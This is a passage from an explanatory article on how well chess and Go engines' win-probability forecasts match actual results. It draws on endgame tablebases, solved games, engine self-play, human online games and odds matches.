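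The other correction is called "deblunder" and is part of the rescorer, a program that processes finished games before the network trains on them. In outline, the rescorer looks for moves that the engine's search judged much worse than the best alternative. For positions before such a move, it replaces some or all of the game result with the search estimate from just before the blunder. Positions after the blunder keep the actual result. In the example, this restores the label to 0.90 if the search estimate was 0.90. If the search was overconfident and gave 0.95, the network learns 0.95, and the results of those games don't correct the error. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* mentions experiments with the same risk, in which developers trained the value head on the search's average value instead of the game result.

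The network that plays in tournaments may also differ from the one that played the training games. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes two families of Leela networks. The T networks learn from their own self-play, and the J networks learn from the T networks' games. The J networks were stronger and played in tournaments at the time. A J network that fits its training data well therefore predicts how games between the weaker T networks would end.

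According to Naphthalin, strong recent networks forecast a draw rate of about 58% from the starting position. Stockfish's FAQ describes a draw rate approaching 100% when top engines of similar strength play each other from balanced openings, especially with more time. The networks' forecast may be right for fast training games with random moves, but it is far too low for these matches. The sample line from 2020 had an even lower draw probability, 32.4%, although Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish drew 71 of the 100 games in that spring's championship final. Version 0.30 added an optional adjustment for the players' strength, applied after the network makes its forecast.

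No reliability curve is known for either Leela Chess Zero or KataGo. Naphthalin writes that the corrections make the predictions more realistic, and the reasoning is sound, but the announcement does not compare forecasts with results. Researchers who study adversarial opponents use KataGo's log loss in self-play as a baseline, but log loss alone does not test calibration. moha's graph would be easy to make from stored self-play games, so its absence is a little surprising.

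### Two early results from DeepMind

DeepMind first trained the value network of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, on positions from complete human games. Positions from one game share a result, and the network memorised these results instead of learning to judge positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When the team switched to 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. A calibration test on an engine's own training positions could be misleading if the engine has memorised their results.

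*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a check of AlphaGo Zero's forecasts against results, but only for very low forecasts. The engine could resign self-play games it rated as almost certainly lost. In 10% of games, the developers turned resignation off and had the engine play to the end, to measure how often it won games it would have resigned. They set the resignation threshold automatically to keep that share below 5%. This check is much weaker than a calibration test, because an engine that forecasts a 1% chance of winning and wins 4% of the time would pass.

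### Openings, time control and opponents

Stockfish's refits are therefore still the most direct evidence from engine games. They establish calibration for one engine playing near-equal versions of itself, at one time control and from one set of openings.

The games in Nurnberg's sample all started from opening books whose names begin with UHO ("unbalanced human openings"), which give one side an advantage from the start. According to the FAQ, so many games would be drawn without them that a test would reveal little about which version is stronger. In the September 2026 sample, only 50% of positions came from drawn games. The score v already reflects the opening advantage, so using these books does not by itself make the model wrong for ordinary games. But a +1.00 that comes from a prepared opening may not lead to a win as often as a +1.00 that comes from a mistake in a balanced game, and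 a fit to UHO games alone cannot show whether the two differ.

The FAQ also warns that fewer games end in draws at very fast time controls, and that a side with a negative evaluation could still win against a weak opponent. Neither situation occurs in the sample, because Nurnberg kept only games between versions within 5 points of each other on a normalised rating scale.

Thinking time affects the forecast as well as the play that follows. The scripts use the evaluations that Stockfish recorded during the games, when it usually had only a second or two per move. A user who analyses a position for an hour gets a score from a much deeper search. Some positions that looked like +1.00 after a second will drop towards 0.00 in that hour, and others will rise well above +2.00. The positions that still show +1.00 are a different group, and Nurnberg's counts don't measure how often Stockfish wins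 from them.

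## Evidence from positions whose true result is known

Stockfish's refits rely on games between fallible engines, but for some positions a computer can work out the true result without any games. Published databases give the result under perfect play (win, draw or loss) for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. Comparing an engine's win probabilities with these results is not a calibration test, because an accurate forecast of self-play can differ from the perfect-play result.

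### Tablebases and solved games

An endgame tablebase covers every legal position with a given set of pieces, including the kings. For each position, it gives the result under perfect play and the moves that preserve that result. Programs build tablebases backwards from the end of the game. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent.

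Many tablebases also give the number of moves to checkmate. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that the Syzygy tablebases instead give the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate. They do this because chess allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so a win that takes too long may not count.

Researchers have also solved some small games. With perfect play, Tic-Tac-Toe is a draw, and the first player wins Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid to line up four. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) checks a network's learned values against exact values in Connect Four and in Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board. No program can solve Go on a full-sized board, but a program can solve certain endgames in which safe stones divide the remaining fights into small, separate areas.

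### Calibrated forecasts that differ from perfect play

Suppose a tablebase lists 1,000 endgames as wins for White, but each win requires a long series of accurate moves. An engine plays all of them against itself, winning 700 as White and drawing 300. A forecast of a 70% chance of a White win and a 30% chance of a draw is perfectly calibrated for these games, even though White would win them all with perfect play. A forecast of a certain win would match the tablebase but be badly overconfident about the engine's own games.

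*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes the network's training target as the expected outcome "under AlphaZero's current policy". A gap between the forecast and the tablebase result is therefore a calibration error only if the engine would play the position well enough to reach the true result. Judging that requires knowing how often the engine makes mistakes.

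### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, counted the mistakes of Leela Chess Zero in endgames with three and four pieces. They took every position in which the choice of move could change the result, 20.7 million in all. A move was a mistake if it turned a win into something less or a draw into a loss, while a slow win was fine. They tested a strong network and a weak one from early in the same training run, after only 60 updates. Each network played once without search, using the policy head alone, and once with 400 simulations per move. Their nine types of endgame add up to these totals:

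| Player | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 2,062,448 | 10.0% |
| Weak network, 400 simulations | 171,949 | 0.83% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,586 | 0.23% |
| Strong network, 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

More than half of the last 714 mistakes came from endgames with a king and a pawn on each side. More search reduced errors further in most endgames. With a queen against a rook, the strong network without search played a losing first move in 2% of the drawn positions. The share fell to 0.029% with 400 simulations and 0.0012% with 1,600.

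Move errors of this size affect what a calibrated forecast should be. If a win takes 30 moves and a mistake is equally likely at each of them, the strong network would keep the win about 93% of the time without search and 99.9% of the time with 400 simulations. With search, and without the random moves of training games, self-play results in these endgames are therefore nearly the same as those of perfect play. A forecast far from the tablebase value is then very probably miscalibrated for self-play too. However, mistakes are not evenly spread. In the queen-against-rook endgames, the engine with search made mistakes only in positions where the decisive line was long, so a long win is less safe than the average error rate implies.

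Haque and colleagues described four positions in detail and left a systematic test of the value head to future work. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. On a scale from −1 to 1, the value head gave the drawing move 0.914 (an expected score of 0.96) and the winning moves 0.850 and 0.386 (expected scores of 0.93 and 0.69). The search estimate stayed highest for the drawing move for 6,000 simulations, and the engine switched to a winning move only at about 12,000.

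In another of the four positions, search made the choice worse. The policy head correctly ranked a winning pawn move slightly ahead of a king move that draws, but the value head rated the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. The engine played the king move with up to 1,600 simulations and reliably played the pawn move only with about 2,700 or more. A small search tree contains few positions, so a wrong value near the root strongly affects the average. Haque and colleagues picked these cases because the engine went wrong in them, so the cases don't show how common such value errors are.

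Accuracy also drops as pieces are added. Haque's thesis extends the tests to five pieces, and Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, report that some of the harder five-piece endgames are far too hard for even the strongest network with deep search. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines in endgames with varying numbers of pieces. They concentrated on unbalanced endgames, where errors are more common, with Black having an extra pawn and White a stronger extra piece. They measured mistakes and average centipawn loss, the value that wrong moves give away in hundredths of a pawn. Both measures assess the choice of move, so they don't show which engine's forecasts are better calibrated.

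### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller ran a similar test on KataGo, using 22 Go endgame puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White plays first and wins each puzzle by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest mistake loses the game. A modified version of each puzzle separates the contested areas more clearly, so the solver can work out the answer. They used the solver to create 126 more positions by playing out nine of the modified puzzles perfectly, and another 371 from parts of a single puzzle. The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

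| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one puzzle | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The high figures in the lower rows make KataGo look stronger than it is, because many of those positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original and modified puzzles usually have one or two.

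Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily, to about 60% on the harder puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse, which they take as a sign that it was partly guessing. In matches against the solver with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the positions from perfect games. This win rate is a different measure from the 100% under perfect play and from KataGo's win rate against itself, which is unknown. The 90.8% figure is also less precise than it looks, because the 126 positions come from only nine puzzles.

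KataGo sometimes misjudged both the best move and the win probability. In one puzzle with a single winning move, its search estimate stayed below 40% for every move even after more than 200,000 visits, and nearly all the later visits went to a losing move. In another, it gave the losing moves high winrates throughout. It found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched for longer.

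Under perfect play, a forecast below 40% in a won position is a large error, but it may still be a good forecast of self-play. If KataGo always picks the losing move, White can win only when the other copy of KataGo makes a mistake later, which may well happen less than 40% of the time. Similarly, a losing move with a high winrate may usually win against an opponent that cannot find the refutation. Testing this would require playing out the puzzles with KataGo on both sides, whereas Husna and Müller's matches had the solver on one side.

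### Value errors in rarely visited positions

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) could check an AlphaZero agent's value head on every legal position in Tic-Tac-Toe, because there are only a few thousand. The agent trained on 500,000 games against itself, with 25 simulations per move. When tested in 1,000 games against a perfect opponent, it turned out to have learned optimal play.

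Its value head was much less reliable. Grupen and colleagues measured the squared difference between the forecast and the perfect-play value, which can be at most 4 on a scale from −1 to 1. An error above 1 is possible only if the network favours the wrong side in a won or lost position. Most errors were small, but some clustered just above 1 and others above 3.5. In a won position, an error of 3.5 means the forecast expected score was below 6.5%. According to their figures, roughly 4% of all positions had an error above 3.

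The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. The average generalisation error was 1.44, which is worse than forecasting a draw every time, because a forecast of 0 is never off by more than 1. A second version of the agent began its training games from random legal positions, so it visited all of them many times, and it made none of the largest errors. The network could therefore learn the right values, and the first version made these errors because it had too little training on the positions.

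The agent could play perfectly with such a value head because optimal players never reach most of the positions where it was wrong, and search can correct a bad value in a game this short. The policy head could also be right when the value head was wrong. In one example, it picked the winning move while the value head forecast a loss. If the agent plays that move and wins, the forecast is wrong for self-play as well as for perfect play. But ordinary self-play games would contain very few such positions, so the agent could easily pass a calibration test on those games.

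Perfect play is also less common in slightly larger games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that standard AlphaZero becomes strong at Connect Four and Chomp, a game of taking bites from a rectangular grid, but does not consistently choose moves that are optimal according to an exact solver.

Grupen and colleagues could not check every position in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, so they searched for errors instead. They made the agent play the move to which it gave the lowest probability, which led to positions that training had probably missed. In 100,000 games of each, they found 10,241 endgame positions with a value error above 1 in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average errors of 2.63 and 2.36. These averages are not comparable with the figures for ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, because they include only positions the network got badly wrong. The counts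 show that such positions are easy to find, but they do not show what share of all positions they make up.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, avoided this selection. They ranked Connect Four positions by their frequency in games played by AlphaZero agents. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank. They then compared the value head's forecasts with an exact solver's results. The squared error tended to be higher for rarer positions, and larger networks had lower errors overall.

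This rise in error is hard to explain as justified uncertainty about how self-play will end. Rare positions in Connect Four come mostly from late in the game, and the solver needs far less time for them than for common ones. An agent should make fewer mistakes from these simpler positions, so its results should be closer to perfect play and its forecasts closer to certainty. Neumann and Gros found instead that the forecasts were less accurate in these positions. The error rose in the same way when measured against the agents' own self-play results, not just against perfect play.

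A larger network does not always solve this. In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, Neumann and Gros found that value errors in all but the largest networks jumped by up to a factor of ten at the point in the ranking where late positions became common. The largest networks forecast late positions better but openings worse, and played worse as a result. In the very largest, errors on early positions fell during training and then rose again. The study measured errors against self-play results and left out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the positions in training.

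### Fortresses and other composed positions

Chess players have long composed positions that people understand and engines misjudge. Many are fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break, whatever its advantage in pieces. In a position devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

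A fortress is difficult for tree search because neither side makes progress. A player can claim a draw once the same position has occurred three times or the 50-move rule applies, which can take up to 100 single moves. Until then, the search averages value-head outputs for positions that all look winning for the side with more pieces. If the value head is wrong about one of them, it is probably wrong about the rest, so averaging does not cancel the errors.

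Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, collected 53 positions of this kind, including fortresses, two of Penrose's positions and variations on them. Small changes make some of the variations wins or losses, so an engine cannot succeed by always forecasting a draw. They scored each engine's forecast rather than its move, and counted the forecast as correct if the engine's evaluation after search was within 0.25 of the true value (0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win).

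AlphaZero was correct on 41% of the positions with a million simulations and 45% with 100 million, so a hundred times more search made little difference. Stockfish 15 gained more from extra time, going from 42% with two minutes per position to 57% with twenty. Another table in the paper gives AlphaZero only 3.64% with a million simulations. That version had a shorter training run, but it is unclear whether this explains so large a gap. The figure also matches two positions out of 55 but no whole number out of 53.

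Raw and search estimates could be wrong in different ways. In one of Penrose's positions, the briefly trained AlphaZero's value head predicted a win for White, and search corrected this to a draw. In the position with the three bishops, the value head also predicted a win for White, but search changed this to a loss, when the correct result was a draw.

Whether these are calibration errors depends on how hard the defence is. In the first position White has only two legal moves and both draw, so self-play would probably end in a draw, and the forecast of a win is wrong whether it is compared with the true value or with the likely self-play result. In the second, only some of White's moves draw, and the policy head gave all of them about the same probability, so an engine that forecasts a loss there might go on to lose. Zahavy and colleagues compared the forecasts with the true values but not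 with the results of games played from the same positions.

The success rates also do not show how often engines misjudge ordinary positions, because people designed or chose this set to trick computers. But the results are good evidence of a weakness in blocked positions, which can be recognised on the board before play continues.

### From endgames to whole games

In Tic-Tac-Toe an experimenter can count how often training visited each position, but in chess and Go the network has to generalise from similar positions. Zahavy and colleagues have some evidence on how similar these must be. They let AlphaZero start half of its self-play games from their 53 puzzle positions, without telling it the answers, and it then got 96% of them right. When they held back 17 positions at random, leaving variations of the same composition in both the training and test sets, it got 88% of the 17 right. When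 they instead held back one of Penrose's positions together with all its variations, it got only 12% right, so practice with one kind of blocked position hardly helped with another.

This makes it plausible that the pattern from small games also holds in large ones, but for types of position rather than single positions. Cyclic groups in Go, which adversarial programs exploit, may be one such type. Grupen and colleagues' agent used a small network and very little search, so the 4% of Tic-Tac-Toe positions where it made large errors can't be used to estimate KataGo's errors.

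Tablebase error rates are also difficult to transfer to real games, because Haque and colleagues counted each position once, whether it occurs in thousands of games or in none. They found that the policy head made more mistakes at win lengths for which the tablebase contains few positions, which fits the pattern in Connect Four, but they did not count how often these positions occurred in training. If mistakes are concentrated in positions that hardly ever arise, the error rate in real games is even lower than in their table. But real games have many more than four pieces for most of their length, and the results with five pieces suggest that difficulty increases quickly as pieces are added.

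For most of a game of chess or Go, nobody knows the true result. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* measures playing strength in Othello and 9×9 Go because exact values are unavailable. Other researchers look for contradictions between an engine's forecasts for equivalent positions, which requires no known result. But the existing endgame studies could be extended with little extra work. A tester could have Leela Chess Zero play tablebase positions against itself, and record the forecast, the result and the perfect-play value of each. If the engine forecasts 0.7 in positions that are won with perfect play and wins 70% of them, its forecasts are accurate but its play is flawed, whereas if it wins nearly all of them, the value head's forecasts are too low.

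## Evidence from the results of human games

The results of many millions of online chess and Go games show how inaccurate an engine's forecast can be when humans play out the position. When Stockfish displays +1.00, the side with the advantage has an expected score of about 0.75 in Stockfish's games against itself. Lichess, a chess server whose users analyse their games with Stockfish, estimates a human player's expected score at about 0.59 for the same evaluation.

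### From centipawns to human results

Lichess converts an evaluation of c centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) into a percentage:

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

This simplifies to 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208c)), a logistic curve that gives 59.1% at +1.00 and 81.3% at +4.00. The figure makes more sense as an expected score than as a chance of winning, which is what Lichess calls it, because a 50% chance of winning for each side in an even position would leave a draw with zero probability.

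*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), a project page by the programmer who fitted the curve, explains where the coefficient comes from. The programmer used 75,000 data points from the server's June 2022 games in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time control was eight minutes or longer. The sample excludes abandoned games, very short games and games that ended because a player ran out of time. These exclusions probably make the curve a little too steep, because a player in a winning position can still lose on time.

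In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, Lichess blogger jk_182 found the curve too flat for grandmasters. The blogger ran Stockfish on about 4,500 recent tournament games and used those with a player rated above 2500 and a rating difference of less than 50 points. Fitting the same type of curve to these games gave a coefficient of 0.007545, about twice as large. The table compares both curves from human games with Stockfish's September 2026 model at its reference amount of material.

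| Displayed evaluation | Stockfish against itself | Grandmasters, classical games | Lichess players, 2300 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.546 |
| +1.00 | 0.750 | 0.680 | 0.591 |
| +1.50 | 0.962 | 0.756 | 0.635 |
| +2.00 | 0.997 | 0.819 | 0.676 |
| +4.00 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.813 |

jk_182 found that the logistic curve overestimates results from +3.00 upwards, so the grandmaster figure for +4.00 is too high. A curve based on the arctangent, which approaches 1 more slowly, was closer to the actual results.

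From +1.00 upwards, humans score less than Stockfish does against itself, because they fail to win some winning positions. At +0.50 they score more, because Stockfish draws 92% of its own games from there, while human opponents make enough mistakes for a half-pawn advantage to lead to a win more often. Stockfish's curve is therefore too low for humans with a small advantage and much too high for those with a large one, so shifting all its forecasts by the same amount would not fix it.

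### Whether the two scales match

In *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a Lichess forum thread, one user asks whether Lichess's centipawns are the same as Stockfish's. Another assumes that they are, and that the same value just implies different chances for humans and engines. This assumption is probably wrong for the published coefficient, which is based on games played before Stockfish adopted its new scale in November 2022. By VandeVondele's conversions, the 50% point was at about +1.34 on the April 2022 scale and +1.67 on the July 2022 scale.

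A position that displays +1.00 today would therefore have displayed between +1.34 and +1.67, depending on which version Lichess was running. The Lichess curve gives 0.62 to 0.65 for those evaluations. Both groups of humans still score well below Stockfish's 0.75, but if jk_182 used a version with the new scale, the difference in units accounts for roughly a third to two thirds of the gap between the groups' scores of 0.59 and 0.68.

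The evaluation scale has also changed since then. According to Next Chess Move, an advantage shown as +0.78 before the September 2026 refit is now shown as roughly +1.00. Lichess's formula converts +0.78 to 57.1% and +1.00 to 59.1%, so a mismatch of this size would change its forecast by only two percentage points. The same mismatch is serious on Stockfish's curve because that curve is much steeper.

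### How ratings change the curve

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of chess players, reports in his post *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) that average score plotted against evaluation v is almost perfectly a logistic curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−av)), where a adjusts for the engine's scale. The curve flattens "only a little" when both players have lower ratings, but it shifts strongly to one side when one player is rated much higher than the other.

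Regan's small flattening seems to contradict the factor of two between the grandmaster and Lichess coefficients. Correcting for the change of units resolves most of the conflict, leaving the grandmaster curve steeper by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.5. Part of the remaining difference may come from thinking time, since jk_182's grandmasters played classical games and the Lichess sample includes games with eight minutes per player. In *Sliding Scale Problems* (2018), Regan warns that logistic curves can turn up everywhere even when the quantities of interest don't follow them, and jk_182's trouble above +3.00 may be an example.

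The sideways shift has a larger effect. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, the same as the grandmaster curve gives for an advantage of about +1.53. If the effects of rating and position add inside the exponential, a grandmaster who is 200 points weaker but has a +1.50 position has roughly even chances. Stockfish's model gives that position an expected score of 0.96.

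Equal ratings don't make humans and engines interchangeable either. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had Stockfish play itself at a strength limited to 1500. Keren converted its evaluations into expected scores with a separate curve for each move number, fitted to these games. He then looked at how often White went on to score from a given converted value, both in the engine's games and in Lichess games between humans rated 1500 to 1520:

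| Converted score | Engine, move 15 | Humans, move 15 | Engine, move 30 | Humans, move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Averaged over all the values Keren tested, humans scored about 0.08 less than the engine. He attributes the gap to calculation errors and time pressure. The engine columns are puzzling. They should match the first column because the curve was fitted to the engine's games, but at move 15 the engine scored only 0.67 where the converted value was 0.75. The gap between engine and humans is probably more reliable than either figure alone. Even so, 1500 on Stockfish's scale may not be the same strength as 1500 on Lichess, and the humans and the engine reached different positions. The comparison therefore mixes concept shift and covariate shift.

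### A test that would separate the two causes

A tester can separate them by having the engine play out positions from human games against itself. Let f be the average forecast for these positions, e the engine's average score from them, and h the average score of the humans. Then

f − h = (f − e) + (e − h).

The first difference is the forecast's error for the engine's own games. Some of that error may also occur in ordinary self-play positions, and only the error beyond that comes from covariate shift. The second difference, e − h, is the effect of the players, because the positions are the same.

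Suppose that f is 0.80, e is 0.76 and h is 0.62, while self-play positions with the same forecast lead to a score of 0.79. The gap between f and h is 0.18. The players account for 0.14 of it (0.76 − 0.62), the unfamiliar positions for 0.03 (0.79 − 0.76), and the engine's error in self-play for the remaining 0.01 (0.80 − 0.79).

The human opponents should have similar ratings, or Regan's shift will distort h. With one position from each of 1,000 games per forecast group, the standard error of e is at most 0.016. An amateur with a good graphics card could easily run this test, but no published study appears to have done so.

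The opening book for Stockfish's September 2026 refit is called UHO_Lichess_4852, which suggests that its openings come from Lichess games. If so, the engine games in the comparison already happen to start from positions that humans reach. That would make unfamiliar openings an unlikely reason for the gap at +1.00. But the engine chooses every move after the book ends, and the resulting positions can be quite different from the middlegames of a 2300-rated player.

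### Positions that engines call equal

The preprint *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examines human results from 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within 0.10 of zero after a deep search. Each position had occurred at least 1,000 times in half a month of sampled Lichess games. Leela Chess Zero agreed with Stockfish about all but one of the positions. On average, the human results were also close to even. With equal ratings, White scored 0.515 in blitz and 0.505 in classical games.

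Individual positions were less balanced. Park measured each position's skew by subtracting the score expected from the ratings and time control from the actual score in every game, then averaging the differences. To check whether the skews were more than noise, Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and tested whether a position's skew in one group predicted its skew in the other. A slope of 0 would mean no relation and a slope of 1 full agreement. The slope was 0.69 when Park compared positions only within the same opening family. Between October 2025 and June 2026, when each measurement was based on more games, it was 0.90.

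The typical skew is small, about 0.018 of a point. Only 71 positions had a skew of at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups, and only four reached 0.10. Differences in Stockfish's evaluation between −0.10 and 0.10 explain about 2% of the variation within opening families. Two strong engines agree about the positions, so a shared error in their evaluations is an unlikely explanation, and the skews look like concept shift. Thinking times support this, because they suggest that the worse-scoring side's moves were probably harder to find. In the positions with a clear skew, players on that side took 4.2 seconds over their next move and players on the other side took 2.5, after adjustment for the time control and stage of the game.

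The main alternative explanation for the skew is that players choose their openings. Someone who has studied a line for years may play it better than their rating suggests, so the skew could come from specialists rather than from the position. Park acknowledges this and plans an experiment that assigns players to sides at random.

Park's data show a much larger discrepancy in the draw probability. With all the pieces on the board, Stockfish's model gives an even position about a 96% chance of a draw. Only 3.8% of the human games were draws among players below 1500, and 5.5% among those at 1800 or above. An expected score of 0.50 is nearly right for these players on average, but the draw probability used to calculate it is about 90 percentage points too high.

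### Odds games

In odds games the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Regan's sideways shift implies that a big enough difference in strength can make up for the missing material, and matches between chess engines and grandmasters have tested this. Naphthalin (2024) recounts in *Leela vs GM David Navara* that, between 2020 and 2022, grandmasters won all four matches in which the engine Komodo started without a knight.

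Leela Chess Zero has since done much better. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), and two TalkChess threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Leela played each match without one of its knights.

| Grandmaster | Date | Time for the human | Leela's network | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
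|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | mostly a few minutes | ordinary | 2, 2, 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | autumn 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | trained for odds | 14, 2, 2 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | mostly a few minutes | trained for odds | 6, 7, 1 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | trained for odds | 1, 5, 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | trained for odds | 13, 2, 1 |

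None of these reports gives an ordinary network's forecast for the starting position. As a rough guide, Stockfish's model gives a side that is +2.00 ahead an expected score of 0.997, and an extra knight is almost certainly worth more than that. Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, averaged 0.125 points per game. Before his match, other players in the world's top 50 had averaged 0.04 points per game in 80 blitz games against the same version, without winning any.

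Benjamin, whose rating of 2473 was far below theirs, scored 56% with an hour on the clock. The starting position was nearly the same (Leela's missing knight alternated between the two sides of the board), so the human's thinking time is the most likely reason for the difference. But eight games is a small sample, and Leela could search only 20,000 nodes per move.

Results with larger handicaps are similar. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5 despite having an extra rook. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event at a club where 17 players with an average rating of 2166 played Leela with an extra rook and 90 minutes each. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. These games are better evidence than casual online games because they were supervised and played for prize money. The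 organisers compared the event with blitz games against top-50 grandmasters and estimate that a human plays about 600 rating points better in classical rook-odds games than in blitz.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the most extreme test. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight, a position that Kaufman, who ran the challenge, calls "resignable". Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 blitz games, mostly against international masters. After Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, beat it over a full series, by 20 to 14. Players volunteered and could stop whenever they liked, so these results don't describe grandmasters in general.

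In odds games, the position matters as well as the opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), ordinary networks played worse the more pieces were missing. They played especially badly without bishops, neglecting the resulting pawn weaknesses as if the bishops were still there. Ordinary training games almost never begin without a bishop, so this pattern is consistent with covariate shift. However, the developers judged the networks by their quality of play and published no forecasts.

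Retraining greatly improved Leela's results. Leela scored 30% against Navara with an ordinary network and 68% against Liang, who had almost the same rating, with a network trained for odds games. Marcogio9 describes the training data as knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players. Training therefore exposed the new network to both the unusual positions and the weaker opponent, and either could explain the improvement.

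*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the usual tree search, Leela's odds play improves only up to about 800 nodes per move when it starts without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, its style approaches that of the strongest engines in normal chess, which are worse at giving odds. This is probably because a deeper search finds replies that refute Leela's traps, which lowers the search estimate even though a human would often miss those replies. The estimate then gets closer to the result between two strong engines and further from the result against a person.

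An adjustment that suits one group of human players can be wrong for another. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. The organisers explain that Leela's settings suit an opponent who can score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger players declined them and often lost.

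### What is known for Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's forecasts on games between human professionals. The mean squared error was a little under 0.2, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. A similar network trained on human games from an online server had a larger error, although it predicted the professionals' moves better. Forecasts learned from self-play therefore contain information about who will win a professional game. But mean squared error alone does not show whether the predicted probabilities match how often players win, and the test did not include weaker players.

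The obvious next step is a reliability diagram for each rank, from beginners to professionals, but none seems to exist for KataGo or for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source engine. Go researchers have mostly used engine estimates to grade human moves rather than checking the estimates against game results. Keren cites a large study of professional games that used such grades to measure how much human decisions improved after superhuman engines appeared. Such a study assumes the engine's winrates are correct, so it cannot test them.

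lightvector's remark that stronger networks give more extreme winrates for the same lead suggests what the diagrams would show: the weaker the players, the closer their results should be to 50% for a given KataGo forecast. How much closer is unknown. The data would be easy to collect, since Go servers record both ranks and results, and a tester would only need to add KataGo's forecasts.

### Lee Sedol's win against AlphaGo

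The best-known failure of a Go engine's forecast in a human game occurred in March 2016, in game 4 of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the leading professionals of his generation. AlphaGo had won the first three games. Lee, playing White, placed move 78 between Black's stones in the centre. AlphaGo replied badly, its position collapsed, and it later resigned. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game that the mistake was at move 79, when the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's win probability was about 70%, and that the estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

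Neither the loss nor the sudden drop proves that 70% was a bad forecast. A calibrated engine still loses 30% of the games in which it makes that forecast, and its estimate has to fall at some point in each of them. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.7 and moves in small steps until the game ends, and let q be the probability that it touches 0.1 on the way. If it never touches 0.1, it must end at 1. Calibration requires its average value to stay at 0.7, so 0.1q + (1 − q) = 0.7. This gives q = 1/3, so large reversals should be common in games that start from a 70% forecast.

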